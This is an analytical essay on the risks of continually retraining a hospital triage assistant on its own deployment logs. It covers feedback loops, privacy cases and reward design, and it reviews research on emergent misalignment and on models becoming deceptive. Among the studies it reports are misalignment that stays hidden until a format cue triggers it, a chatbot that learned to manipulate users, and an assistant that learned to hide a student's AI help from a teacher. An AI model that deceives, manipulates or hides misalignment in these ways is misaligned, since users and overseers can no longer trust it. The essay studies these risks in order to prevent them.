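Nobody appears to have shown that training on a real deployment log causes emergent misalignment. The risk is hard to dismiss, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists triggers that include bad advice, reinforcement learning and even harmless or unrelated data. However, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that harmless versions of the usual datasets don't cause comparable misalignment.

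The format of the data may matter as much as its content. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found web pages about villains and domination that seemed to be a source of the malicious personas. Training on these pages did not reliably misalign a model, but training on artificial requests and answers with the same content did. Deployment logs also consist of requests and answers.

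The log also contains wrong answers. In the earlier example, nurses miss eight of the assistant's errors each day, so about 1.6% of the log is bad advice that looks approved. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed wrong medical advice into ordinary training data and tested whether models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure. With 1% bad advice, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell by about 25% and Llama 3.1 8B's by 8%. But their bad advice was deliberately wrong, while the triage assistant's errors would mostly be honest mistakes, such as underestimating a dizzy spell. The result for insecure code written for teaching suggests this difference may matter.

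Hu and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a test on a live service. They simulated therapy chats, had the simulated users rate the assistant, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the conversations with the highest ratings. Some of the users were biased towards unethical answers. The rate of deception on a separate test was:

| Training | Deception rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26.9% |
| No biased users | 27.9% |
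| 10% biased users | 30.5% |
| 20% biased users | 28.8% |
| 50% biased users | 33.5% |
| All users biased | 36.5% |

The evidence is weak for Hu and colleagues' conclusion that a model becomes more dishonest when only 10% of its users are biased. The percentages imply that the test had fewer than 200 questions, so the rise from 27.9% to 30.5% is a difference of about four answers. The rate was also lower with 20% biased users than with 10%. The rise with 50% or more biased users is easier to believe.

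A study with real users could settle this fairly cheaply. Kleine Buening and colleagues have already trained models on real conversations, but their main results don't include a test of refusals. Until someone repeats such training and measures refusals and honesty before and after, a hospital should treat the loss of refusals as likely, and emergent misalignment from training on logs as possible but unproven.

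### Three routes to changed goals

If an assistant keeps learning for months, its goals might change as well as its habits. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes three ways this could happen, some with much more evidence than others.

The best-supported concern is that developers lose control over how training generalises. A company can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour before release, but a deployed model learns from whatever work it is given. The post compares this to people whose jobs slowly change them, such as staff who become less honest about their time because their employer rewards billable hours. Emergent misalignment shows that the effects of narrow training can spread this way, and a chatbot that learned to manipulate simulated users shows that ordinary approval can reward harm. Neither result comes from an assistant that has been learning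 from deployment for months.

The argument about reflection is more speculative. An agent that thinks about its goals might come to see them as special cases of some simpler goal, as a person might move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. A conflict between goals could prompt this. For example, a triage assistant that has to avoid both missed emergencies and needless trips might decide that one of these always comes first. Today, a model usually loses such a conclusion when the conversation ends, but a model that continues to learn could keep it. The post offers no experiments to support this argument and acknowledges that several other researchers disagree with it. A triage assistant also has far fewer opportunities to reflect on its purpose than an agent that runs a long project by itself.

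The third possibility is that goals spread between copies of a model. At present, copies influence each other only indirectly. The post cites reports of chatbot personas that persuaded users to share prompts that would produce the same persona in other people's chats. Copies that share a memory or weight updates could influence each other directly, though nobody has yet documented this for goals. The triage line would be exposed to this risk if several hospitals shared one store of notes. Such a store can weaken refusals even when the weights are fixed.

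### Repairing safety as fast as it fades

Fast updating could also make an assistant safer. When a model behaves badly in a situation nobody foresaw, its developer could retrain it within hours, and the post suggests this might be a more robust fix than adding another line to the prompt. Some evidence supports this. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI restored good behaviour in a misaligned model with just a few hundred harmless examples. The model in the CLaaS experiment also became much better at following its rules by training on attacks while in service.

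A developer could therefore repeat safety training before every release. According to *TRACE* (2026), repeating the full process for each customised model costs too much, so researchers instead train briefly on safety examples or merge weights. These methods make the model safer but somewhat less useful. The post describes a hypothetical schedule like Cursor's, with a little training in good character each day before the new version goes into service.

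Repairing a misaligned model may only hide the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. On ordinary questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked it to answer in the form of Python code, which resembled the insecure training data, the rate was 22.3%. Training first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour left the same kind of hidden misalignment.

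In another of their experiments, the model learned from recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It answered "I feel bored on a road trip" safely every time, but gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of questions about being bored on a fishing trip.

The equivalent cue on the triage line would be the format of a call. If the faulty examples came from the log and the repair used ordinary chat, the assistant might refuse the father's question about sleeping pills when a tester types it in plain conversation, but answer it when a nurse enters it as "M, 2 yrs, won't settle, parent asks re sedative dose". The developer should write both the safety examples and the tests in the nurses' shorthand, and keep the two sets separate.

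## How the assistant changes the data it learns from

Patients' outcomes are the best evidence a triage line has about its advice, but the advice also affects those outcomes. This creates a feedback loop, in which the assistant's outputs change the data it later learns from. Retraining can then make a useful assistant worse even if the log records every outcome correctly.

Suppose the assistant flags 100 callers in one quarter, 30 of whom would get worse without prompt care. Nurses act on the flags, and prompt care reduces that number to 15. The developer retrains the assistant on these outcomes. The new version estimates the risk for such callers at 15%, below the 20% threshold for flagging, so it stops flagging them. In the next quarter, 30 out of 100 such callers get worse because they no longer receive prompt care.

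If the developer retrains again on only the latest quarter's data, the estimate goes back to 30% and the flags return. The assistant would alternate like this indefinitely. Compared with never retraining it, about 30 more people would get worse each year.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a victim of its own success. In the paper's example, a program predicts that a patient's blood pressure will soon fall, doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the pressure holds. The warning then looks like a false alarm in the record.

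Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance, so they don't receive ECMO, and they die. After retraining, the model gives similar patients a 0% chance. On the triage line, if the nurse tells a caller to rest, the caller may never have the scan that would have revealed an illness, and the log will seem to confirm the advice.

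Accuracy after deployment is therefore a poor guide to whether a model helps. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simple setting that a model can harm patients while separating high-risk from low-risk cases as well as it did before deployment, or better. It also shows that a model whose predicted risks match outcomes both before and after deployment has changed nothing. The developer of the triage assistant mistook its benefit for an error when it predicted that 30 callers would get worse and only 15 did.

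### Why more of the same data does not help

With 100 flagged callers, the developer's estimate of 15% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. With 10,000, the margin shrinks to 0.7 points, but the estimate is still 15%. That is the wrong number for the alarm to use, because it measures the risk for callers who receive prompt care, and the alarm should depend on the risk without that care.

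Keeping old data delays the problem. If the developer starts with 100 earlier callers, 30 of whom got worse, and each quarter adds 100 flagged callers, 15 of whom got worse, the overall share who got worse falls from 30% to 22.5%, then 20%, then 18.75%. The assistant stops flagging after three quarters instead of one.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. Let θ be the model's parameters, D(θ) the distribution of cases and outcomes once people use that model, and ℓ(*Z*; θ) the model's error on a case *Z*. The performative risk is the model's average error on the data it induces:

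PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(*Z*; θ) ], with *Z* drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining on the data its deployment produces gives back the same model. The triage assistant in the example has no stable version, because retraining on data collected while it flags gives a model that does not flag, and vice versa. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining alternates forever.

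Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how much the data change when the parameters change, γ is the minimum curvature of the error function, and β limits how fast its gradient can change. Roughly, the condition requires that small changes in the model cause only small changes in how people respond. A fixed alarm threshold breaks this condition because a tiny change in the estimate can start or stop prompt care for everyone.

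If the assistant instead displays the risk as a number, θ, and nurses act more often when θ is higher, the true share of patients who get worse could be 0.30 − 0.5θ. Then ε is 0.5. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. Starting from 30%, successive retrainings give predictions of 15%, 22.5%, 18.75% and 20.6%, which converge to 20%.

At that point the assistant predicts that 20 in 100 callers will get worse, and 20 do. If it had kept displaying 30%, only 15 would have. The performatively optimal prediction is 27.5%, at which about 16 get worse. It overstates the risk, but its average squared error is lower than at 20% because outcomes are easier to predict when fewer callers get worse. Neither definition includes callers' health. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk.

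The hospital would not know ε in practice, and the error function of a language model lacks the simple curved shape that the theorem requires. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reports that researchers have extended the convergence results to neural networks. But the hospital would learn from convergence only that the numbers had stopped changing.

Hardt (2026) gives a more optimistic result in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proving that if outcomes depend partly on something the model cannot influence, suitably restrained retraining can recover that signal even when the model's influence is much stronger. However, this recovers only the ranking of cases, not the absolute numbers. A ranking is enough for recommending videos, but an alarm that triggers at 20% needs the absolute number.

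Even the ranking can be wrong if prompt care helps some callers more than others. For example, one group might have an untreated risk of 30% and outcomes that follow the formula above, while another has a risk of 25% that care does not change. With retraining, the predicted risk settles at 20% for the first group and 25% for the second. The assistant would then give priority to the second group, which prompt care cannot help.

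### Two simulations with hospital records

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a self-fulfilling loop using 31,269 intensive-care records, in which about 10% of patients had died. When the model wrongly predicted a death and the simulated doctor trusted it, the researchers changed the patient's outcome to death, as if the doctor had given only palliative care. They then updated the model on the altered records.

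Without the loop, a model updated every year did much better than one trained only on the first two years, but with the loop it did worse. Another test began with a model set to raise false alarms for 20% of the patients who would survive. This rate rose with each update while AUROC, the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients, stayed stable, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed the increase.

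Small updates on only the newest data did worst, which counts against online updating. The damage was slower when updates included the original training data or when doctors sometimes ignored the model. Refitting on the past year alone was also among the worst choices, although earlier research on the same hospital had found it the best. The Toronto study, in which retraining worked best with the latest 60 days, also used records that its simulated model could not affect. So did *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, in which retraining twice a year raised average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893. Such studies measure the benefit of keeping up with change but not the harm done when a model affects the data it later learns from.

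In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022; published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the kind of loop in the triage example, using the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In the simulation, a model predicted deaths in intensive care, doctors acted on some of the correct predictions, and a share of those patients survived. The researchers then retrained the model on data that included these survivals.

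ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. Specificity is the share of survivors for whom the model correctly raises no alarm. In one example from the preprint, only 5% of correct predictions had prevented a death. With the model set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors. That period was unusually bad. Across all retrainings at the same rate, specificity fell on average from 0.60 to 0.48. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as the triage assistant did.

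One model can also distort the data another learns from. When a model that predicted kidney injury had prevented some injuries and the deaths that would have followed, a new model for predicting deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. The triage line's developer therefore needs to know what other software influences patients' care.

Both studies simulated doctors' responses and used conventional prediction models, so their percentages don't apply to a language assistant. But the loop comes from the outcomes in the record, so a language model that learns from the same record has the same problem. People who run real services already worry about this. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that Scottish family doctors could already see and act on an older version of a risk score while its developers were preparing a new one.

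### Recording the advice and the action

The developer can separate a caller's risk from the effect of care only if the log records what the assistant advised, what the nurse did and what happened to the caller. The developer can then estimate the risk for each type of caller with and without prompt care, which Balcarcel and colleagues call prediction under intervention.

The record alone isn't enough, because nurses have reasons for what they do. Suppose they overrule the flag for 20 of the 100 callers because those 20 sound well on the phone. Two of the 20 get worse, as do 14 of the 80 who receive prompt care. In the log, 17.5% of callers get worse with prompt care and 10% without it, so care looks harmful. The developer has to adjust for what the nurses heard, which is possible only if the nurses recorded it.

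Discarding the affected cases is simpler. Adam and colleagues got their best results by excluding from the new training data every patient the model had predicted would die. In Vaid and colleagues' retraining simulation, neither dropping treated patients nor marking them in the data fully restored specificity. On the triage line, dropping flagged callers would preserve the original 30% estimate, but the developer would never find out if the true risk changed.

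Vaid and colleagues point out that treatment cannot change a diagnosis that was already true when the model made its prediction. Training on such diagnoses is therefore safer than training on outcomes that treatment can change, provided that callers who stay at home also get a diagnosis.

The most direct remedy is to have nurses judge some cases without seeing the assistant's flag. The hospital could hide the flag for ten randomly chosen callers in every 100 whom the assistant would flag. If the nurses then gave none of those ten prompt care, three would get worse on average instead of 1.5. Collecting 100 such cases would take ten quarters and could leave 15 more people worse off, and the resulting estimate would have a margin of error of nine points. Good nurses would recognise some of these callers anyway, which would reduce the harm. But the hospital would still be withholding a warning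 it believes in from people who get nothing in return.

Randomising the assistant's advice is hard to justify for suspected strokes, but easier near the alarm threshold, where doctors may honestly disagree about whether prompt care is worthwhile. Hospitals could also adopt the assistant at different times, in random order, and compare their callers' outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues favour trials that randomise whole units or hospitals, but warn that they can be costly or unethical, and can take so long that the model is out of date when they end. Adam and colleagues object to randomising the advice because clinicians would lose trust in a system that treated two similar patients differently.

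### Nurses who come to follow the assistant

The loop also affects the nurses' judgement. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a framework for clinicians, describes automation bias, in which clinicians defer to an algorithm even when their own judgement would have been right. A nurse who has seen the assistant give good advice 1,000 times has a sensible reason to check it less, but her agreement is then no longer independent evidence that the advice is good.

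In the earlier example, nurses objected to four of the assistant's 12 daily errors and to 5% of its correct answers. If after a year they objected to only one error and 1% of the correct answers, their acceptance rate would rise from about 94% to 99%, and the dashboard would show an improvement. The assistant would still make 12 errors a day, but 11 would pass without objection instead of eight, so a developer who trained on acceptance would get more bad examples.

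Hardt's theory also covers language models that train on a mixture of their own output and independent text. If 10% of each round's data is independent and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and the independent source shrinks by a tenth each round and halves in about seven rounds. If all the data comes from the model, the gap never shrinks. If the developer keeps all the old data and adds new data in the same proportions, progress is much slower, and each halving of the gap eventually multiplies the total number of rounds needed by about 1,000. These results assume unlimited data and perfect training, but they suggest that a modest supply of independent judgement is valuable. Advice that a nurse accepts without thinking counts as model output, even though the log records it under her name.

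Tests of systems that learn from approval can easily miss this. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that stores answers clinicians have approved and uses them as examples for later questions. In the main feedback experiment, the researchers supplied reference answers to 299 questions in place of experts' corrections, then tested the system on 1,201 others. This is a fair test of learning from correct feedback, but it can't show whether experts would come to rely on the system, because no experts gave the corrections.

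A hospital could collect independent judgements with little disruption by having the nurse choose a level of urgency before the screen shows the advice on a random 5% of calls, or 25 a day. No caller would lose the benefit of the assistant, and the hospital could see whether nurses' own judgements are getting worse. But these calls don't show what would have happened without prompt care, so they cannot replace the record of actions and outcomes.

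### An incentive to change the users

The changes described so far are accidental. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when training would favour such changes because they raise the score. A news recommender rewarded for predicting clicks can improve its predictions or make its users more predictable, for instance by driving away those with unusual tastes. It has an incentive to change its users whenever doing so would raise its score. Krueger and colleagues call this incentive hidden if the training method would not lead the system to exploit it.

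They tested this with a game in which one action earned an extra half point immediately but lost a full point in the next round. A learner trained only on immediate reward should take the half point, and ordinary learners did. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several learners in parallel and regularly replaced the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. With this loop, the learners often gave up the half point to improve their next round, although nobody had changed the reward. Q-learning, another common method, led to the same behaviour in three of five runs without any outer loop.

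In a simulated news service, the outer loop made recommendations more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. Krueger and colleagues built these shifts into the simulation, so the results show that selection can speed them up, but not how common they are in real services.

A triage developer could create such an outer loop without meaning to, by trying several versions and keeping the one whose advice nurses accept most often. If half the calls go to trusting nurses, who accept 98% of the advice, and half to sceptical nurses, who accept 80%, the average acceptance rate is 89%. A version that irritated the sceptical nurses so much that they stopped using it would score 98%, and the developer would keep it even though its advice was no better. Unlike the chatbot that learned to manipulate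 a few receptive users, this version could be selected while treating every nurse the same.

Krueger and colleagues proposed moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefits from the changes it has caused. This largely worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation. The equivalent in hospitals would be to rotate versions of the assistant between sites. A developer can remove this particular advantage more directly by counting every nurse on the rota, including those who have stopped using the assistant, when comparing versions, and by choosing between them based on diagnoses instead of acceptance.

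## People who are affected but do not use the assistant

Callers never use the assistant themselves, but online updating can involve them in three ways. Their words can become training data, their reactions or medical outcomes can serve as a reward signal, and they bear the risk when the developer experiments. In the 2:10 call, the son spoke for his mother, who had the stroke, and she may not know that a nurse typed her symptoms into a computer.

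Developers often know that their systems affect people who don't use them, but they rarely involve those people in development. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems, mostly about one specific system each. 32% of participants said that their system affected people who didn't use it, but only 11% had involved such people in its development. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. By comparison, 58% had involved typical users. Teams that expected to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve it.

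Most participants came from an online research platform and worked in many industries, so the percentages may not hold for medical software, though the reasons may apply better there. Eight of the ten people Kallina and colleagues interviewed saw possible conflicts between their employer's commercial interests and what outsiders might say. One had warned of serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about bad press.

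### Lee Luda and the other half of the conversation

In South Korea, Scatter Lab trained a chatbot called Lee Luda on private messages. Luda had the persona of a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, Scatter Lab had collected KakaoTalk messages through two earlier apps, Text At and Science of Love. It used about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users to develop Luda, without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses.

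The apps' login terms mentioned "new service development". In April 2021, the Korean privacy regulator decided that agreeing to these terms was not explicit consent, because users could not have guessed that their messages would go into a chatbot. It fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations, or roughly 15 cents for each user whose messages the company had taken. Private lawsuits may cost more. In June 2025, a Seoul court awarded plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each, according to Hogan Lovells' *South Korea*. The court rejected Scatter Lab's arguments that it had disguised the data sufficiently and that the training was scientific research. Scatter Lab appealed.

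According to Future of Privacy Forum, the regulator's reasoning concerned the apps' users. But each conversation also contained someone else's messages. Users could have read the login terms, but a friend or partner who had never installed the apps had none to read. The mother on the triage line is in the same position. Even if her son agreed to let the hospital train on the call, he would be agreeing on her behalf.

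Luda also shows that deleting stored text is much easier than undoing training. Scatter Lab trained Luda on the messages and also put 100 million of them, all from women in their twenties, into a database from which Luda chose its replies. Deleting a message from that database would stop Luda from repeating it but would not change what the network had learned from it. Scatter Lab also could not recall copies of the models it had posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site, along with 1,431 messages that revealed names, places and relationships.

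### Crisis Text Line's two uses of the same messages

A hospital could reply that it uses old calls to help new callers and isn't building a chatbot for entertainment. Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message, reasoned similarly. *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (boyd, 2022) is a founding board member's account of how the charity's uses of its data grew.

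The charity had to store conversations so that one volunteer could take over from another. It then used them to train volunteers and, at busy times, to identify which incoming messages came from people in the most physical danger. Texters had not explicitly consented to either use. The terms of service allowed both, but boyd assumed that nobody in a crisis would read them. boyd still concluded that not using the conversations to train volunteers would be unethical, because better training would help the next person.

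The board went further when it let the charity's founder start Loris.ai, a for-profit company to teach similar skills to businesses' staff. Crisis Text Line kept a stake in Loris and gave it controlled access to conversations with identifying details removed. Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, responded that commercial research on such messages crossed an ethical line, no matter how carefully the charity had removed those details. Crisis Text Line pointed out that it automatically sent its terms in reply to every first message. In the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, Jennifer King of Stanford questions whether this amounted to "actual meaningful, emotional, fully understood consent".

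Within days, the charity ended the arrangement, and boyd wrote that voting for it had been a mistake. boyd's argument for learning from conversations is still good when the lessons go back to the same service, but it is much weaker when they go into a product for somebody else. This is a problem for the triage line, because its developer might pool calls from many hospitals and use them in a product that it sells elsewhere. A caller who would gladly help the next caller might refuse to help improve that product.

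In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022), Crisis Text Line said it had asked Loris to delete the data but did not mention any models Loris had built from them. Under the charity's *Privacy Policy*, last updated in April 2026, a texter can request the removal of a conversation by sending the word DELETE. But the charity can share anonymised data for any reason, keeps them indefinitely, and cannot take back what it has already shared.

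### What the law covers

Kakao Pay, a Korean payment company, sent customers' information to Alipay to help calculate a score for how likely users of Apple's services were to miss payments. The information included data about customers who didn't use Apple's services. In 2026, a Korean court found that customers' consent to identity checks and billing did not extend to the score, according to Edaily. The regulator had already imposed a penalty of 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) on Kakao Pay, announced together with penalties against Apple and Alipay (PIPC, 2025).

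In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives health information extra protection. It also generally requires an organisation to inform people when it gets their data from somebody else, as the hospital does when the son describes his mother's symptoms. People can ask an organisation to erase their data, though there are exceptions, including some for public health and research. The looser American privacy rules for health records let a hospital use patients' records to improve its own services without asking them, and don't apply to records from which it has properly removed identifying details. An American caller may therefore have no right under those rules to keep an anonymised call out of training.

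A company's own terms can protect people more than the law does. OpenAI's promise not to train on conversations in ChatGPT for Clinicians covers whatever doctors type about their patients. But patients are not OpenAI's customers in this arrangement, so OpenAI would not have to ask them before changing the promise.

### Removing a caller from the weights

If the mother asks the hospital to delete her call, it can remove the log entry and any notes based on it. The note about dizziness in the earlier example gives the date and time of the call and the diagnosis. Those details let the hospital trace the rule to its evidence, but they could also identify one patient. The hospital could replace them with a code and keep the rule, since a rule to ask dizzy callers about their speech reveals nothing about her.

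Removing a call's influence from the model's weights is harder because training doesn't store each call in a separate place. The only certain way is to go back to a version from before the call and train again without it. This is manageable with quarterly releases if the developer starts each one from the same original model. The developer then leaves the deleted calls out of training for the next release and retires the old version.

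With Cursor's five-hour cycle, each version builds on the one before, so if the mother asked for deletion after 30 days, the developer would have to repeat 144 updates. Even that would not remove every trace of her call, because the later log contains nurses' reactions to versions trained on it. A developer can instead train the model to stop producing particular information, which is called unlearning. This takes less computation, but it is difficult to prove that the information is gone and not just harder to elicit.

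Regulators can order a company to destroy a model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. A hospital can prepare for such an order by keeping each site's training in a separate adapter.

### A reward that leaves out the caller

Keeping callers' words out of training does not protect callers from the results of training on nurses' reactions. Suppose the developer compares two versions of the assistant:

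| Version | Calls on which the nurse approves | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2 per 1,000 calls |
| B | 85% | 1 per 1,000 calls |

If the reward is nurses' approval, A scores higher than B. At 500 calls a day, A misses one emergency a day and B misses one every two days, so choosing A means missing about 180 more emergencies a year.

The developer could instead subtract *k* points for each missed emergency. Per 1,000 calls, A would score 900 − 2*k* and B would score 850 − *k*. B scores higher only if *k* is greater than 50, which means a missed emergency counts for more than 50 approvals. Few people would object to that weighting, but a developer who trains on approval alone has set *k* to zero.

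Missing records also reduce the effective weight. Suppose the hospital learns the outcome of only 40% of missed emergencies and treats the rest as if nothing had gone wrong. Per 1,000 calls, the log will contain 0.8 missed emergencies for A and 0.4 for B, and B will win only if *k* is greater than 125. A hospital in a town where many patients go elsewhere for treatment would need a higher *k* to make the same choice.

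The difference in approval also shows up much sooner than the difference in missed emergencies. If the hospital sends half its calls to each version, it needs about 1,400 calls, or three days, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in approval at the usual level of statistical significance. For the same chance of detecting the difference in missed emergencies, it needs about 47,000 calls, or 94 days. A developer who updates weekly will therefore see good evidence for A every week and almost none for B.

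Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly object that training chatbots to please the current user leaves effects on other people mostly invisible. They propose adding constraints on harm to others. On the triage line, the developer could reject any version that misses more than 1.5 emergencies per 1,000 calls and then choose the one nurses like best. This would select B without anyone having to decide how many approvals a missed emergency is worth. However, they mainly propose an optional mode for people seeking advice about their own lives, and a caller can't switch on an option in the nurse's software.

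### The homework experiment

The first version of the OpenClaw-RL paper, from March 2026, contains a good, though unintended, example of a third party whose interests the reward ignores. Wang and colleagues had a language model play a student who used an assistant for maths homework and didn't want anyone to notice. The assistant learned from the student's reactions. The model that played the student also scored how well the assistant's first answer to each problem suited the student's preference.

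The average score, which also covered a second simulated user, rose from 0.17 to 0.81 after 16 updates. After 36 problems with the student, the assistant had stopped using bold type and separating its steps. In one example, it replaced a list of calculations with a casual paragraph that reached the same answer.

The student's teacher is an affected third party, because the teacher needs to know what the student can do and the assistant became better at hiding it. Training improved the score, but the score measured only how well the answer satisfied the student, so nothing in the reward could have discouraged the hiding.

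The second simulated user was the teacher, who used the same kind of assistant to grade the AI-written homework and wanted friendly, specific comments. After 24 rounds of grading, the assistant had learned to write comments such as "Your step-by-step approach is fantastic!" Both the student and the teacher could be satisfied with their assistants even though the student might have learned no maths.

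A prompt in an expanded version of the paper tells the simulated student to ask for explanations and not to hide the assistant's help. This removes the conflict by giving the student better intentions, but the reward still has no term for the teacher. Real users would have their own intentions. A nurse under pressure to keep calls short might reward summaries that make a rushed assessment look thorough, and those summaries would mislead the doctor who later relied on them.

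### Trying things out on callers

Training by reward also requires experiments, because the developer can't learn how well an answer works unless the assistant sometimes gives it. Two callers with the same symptoms could therefore get different advice by chance. If the developer tried unusual advice on 5% of calls, that would be 25 calls a day, and on average one of them would be an emergency.

Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, include experimentation among the harms that companies impose on others. The company benefits from the experiment, while users and their surroundings bear the risk. On the triage line, the nurse can at least reject strange advice, but the caller doesn't know about the experiment and so can't refuse to take part.

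A hospital would need approval from an ethics committee, and usually the patients' consent, to compare two drugs in this way. Software companies routinely compare two versions of a product without either. The triage assistant is software, but its effect on a caller may be closer to a drug's, so the medical standard seems more appropriate.

Refusing to experiment also puts callers at risk, because if the hospital already uses A and never tests B, it will go on missing about 180 more emergencies a year than it needs to. But it can learn a lot about B before B's advice puts any caller at risk. In a replay of the 1,000 emergency calls that the developer set aside for testing, A would miss about 50 and B about 25, a difference that the developer would probably detect. The developer could then run both on new calls, show nurses only A's advice, and compare the advice from both with the later diagnoses.

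Neither test would show how nurses respond to B, so the hospital might still need a trial with real callers. In the 94-day comparison, the hospital would miss about 23 more emergencies than if it had used B for every call. An ethics committee could weigh those additional missed emergencies against what the hospital still needed to learn. When testing features such as wording, the developer can limit the experiment to answers that doctors consider equally safe.

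### Complaints and linked outcomes

The simplest way to hear from callers is to ask them. According to Crisis Text Line's *Data Philosophy*, the charity invites feedback at the end of every text conversation. A hospital could message callers for feedback the next day, when they have had time to find out whether the advice was right.

The people who reply will not be typical. Those who have died cannot reply, and those still in hospital may not. Suppose the assistant misses one emergency per 1,000 calls from people who speak the hospital's main language and three per 1,000 from people who need an interpreter. If half the affected families in the first group complain but only a tenth of those in the second do, the hospital will get 0.5 complaints per 1,000 calls from the first group and 0.3 from the second. A developer who relied on complaint rates would conclude that the assistant served the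 second group better. Doctors should investigate complaints, but the developer shouldn't use them directly as a reward.

People can also game a feedback system. Overdorf and colleagues give the example of Waze, a navigation app that sent heavy traffic through quiet streets and gave residents who didn't use it no explicit way to object. Some residents reported false road closures and traffic jams so that Waze would send drivers elsewhere. Callers who learned that slurred speech brings faster care could also claim to have it, and an organised group could poison the training data with complaints. The residents had a real grievance, though, and a channel for complaints might have made them less likely to file false reports.

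Asking for feedback can expose the caller too. A text message about last night's overdose could appear on a phone that the caller shares with a parent or an abusive partner. During the call, the hospital should agree with the caller on a safe way to get in touch later, or it should leave the medical details out of the message.

Outcome records matched to calls, such as discharge letters, include people who never complain. These records are the best source for the missed-emergency figure, but matching them requires names and dates of birth, possibly from several hospitals. The hospital can do the matching itself and tell the developer only whether each call was an emergency. It should also remove the exact time and replace the exact age with a range. In a small town, a neighbour might recognise a 71-year-old woman who had a stroke after a call at 2:10, even without her name.

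### Panels and excluded calls

A panel of former callers and their families could help choose *k*, or the limit on missed emergencies, and decide whether the developer may use calls in other products. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes a precedent in a volunteer food delivery service, where drivers, donors, recipients and staff jointly designed the matching system. Researchers built a model of each person's preferences and had the models vote by ranking the options, with more points for higher ranks. The researchers reported that the new system distributed food better and that participants thought it was fairer.

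A triage panel would mostly attract people with the time and health to attend, so the hospital would have to recruit others deliberately and pay them. It should also consult the panel early. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, developers mostly involved outsiders in testing prototypes or ease of use. By then, the developer of a triage assistant would probably have chosen the reward, so the panel could only comment on the screen layout.

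*FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) offers a template for recording whom a developer consulted, what they said, which changes the developer considered and what effect the chosen change had. The record can't force the developer to follow the panel's advice, but it makes ignoring the advice easier to spot. The template counts anyone the system may affect as an end user. A triage developer should therefore list nurses and callers separately, because otherwise it could consult only nurses and report that it had heard from the people affected.

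The hospital could also keep callers' words out of training by replacing the nurse's summary with an age range and a list of coded symptoms, though this would lose details that nobody had thought to code. Deleting the caller's side of the conversation wouldn't work, because the summary is almost all information about the patient, and the model would learn nothing from advice without symptoms. Callers could also have the right to opt out, as long as opting out never affects their care and the nurse doesn't have to explain this right during an emergency.

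The hospital might exclude from training all calls about very sensitive subjects, such as overdoses, abuse or suicide. But an assistant that never learns from overdose calls may keep making the same mistakes on them. Doctors could write realistic practice cases with volunteers who have been through an overdose, and the developer could train the assistant on those cases instead.

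## Whether harmful drift can be caught in time

Counting injured callers is the most direct way to find out whether an update has made the assistant more dangerous, but serious injuries may be too rare for this to work in time. Suppose the assistant's advice leads to a death or lasting injury on 1 call in 10,000, and a new version doubles that rate. At 500 calls a day, the triage line would go from one such case every 20 days to one every 10.

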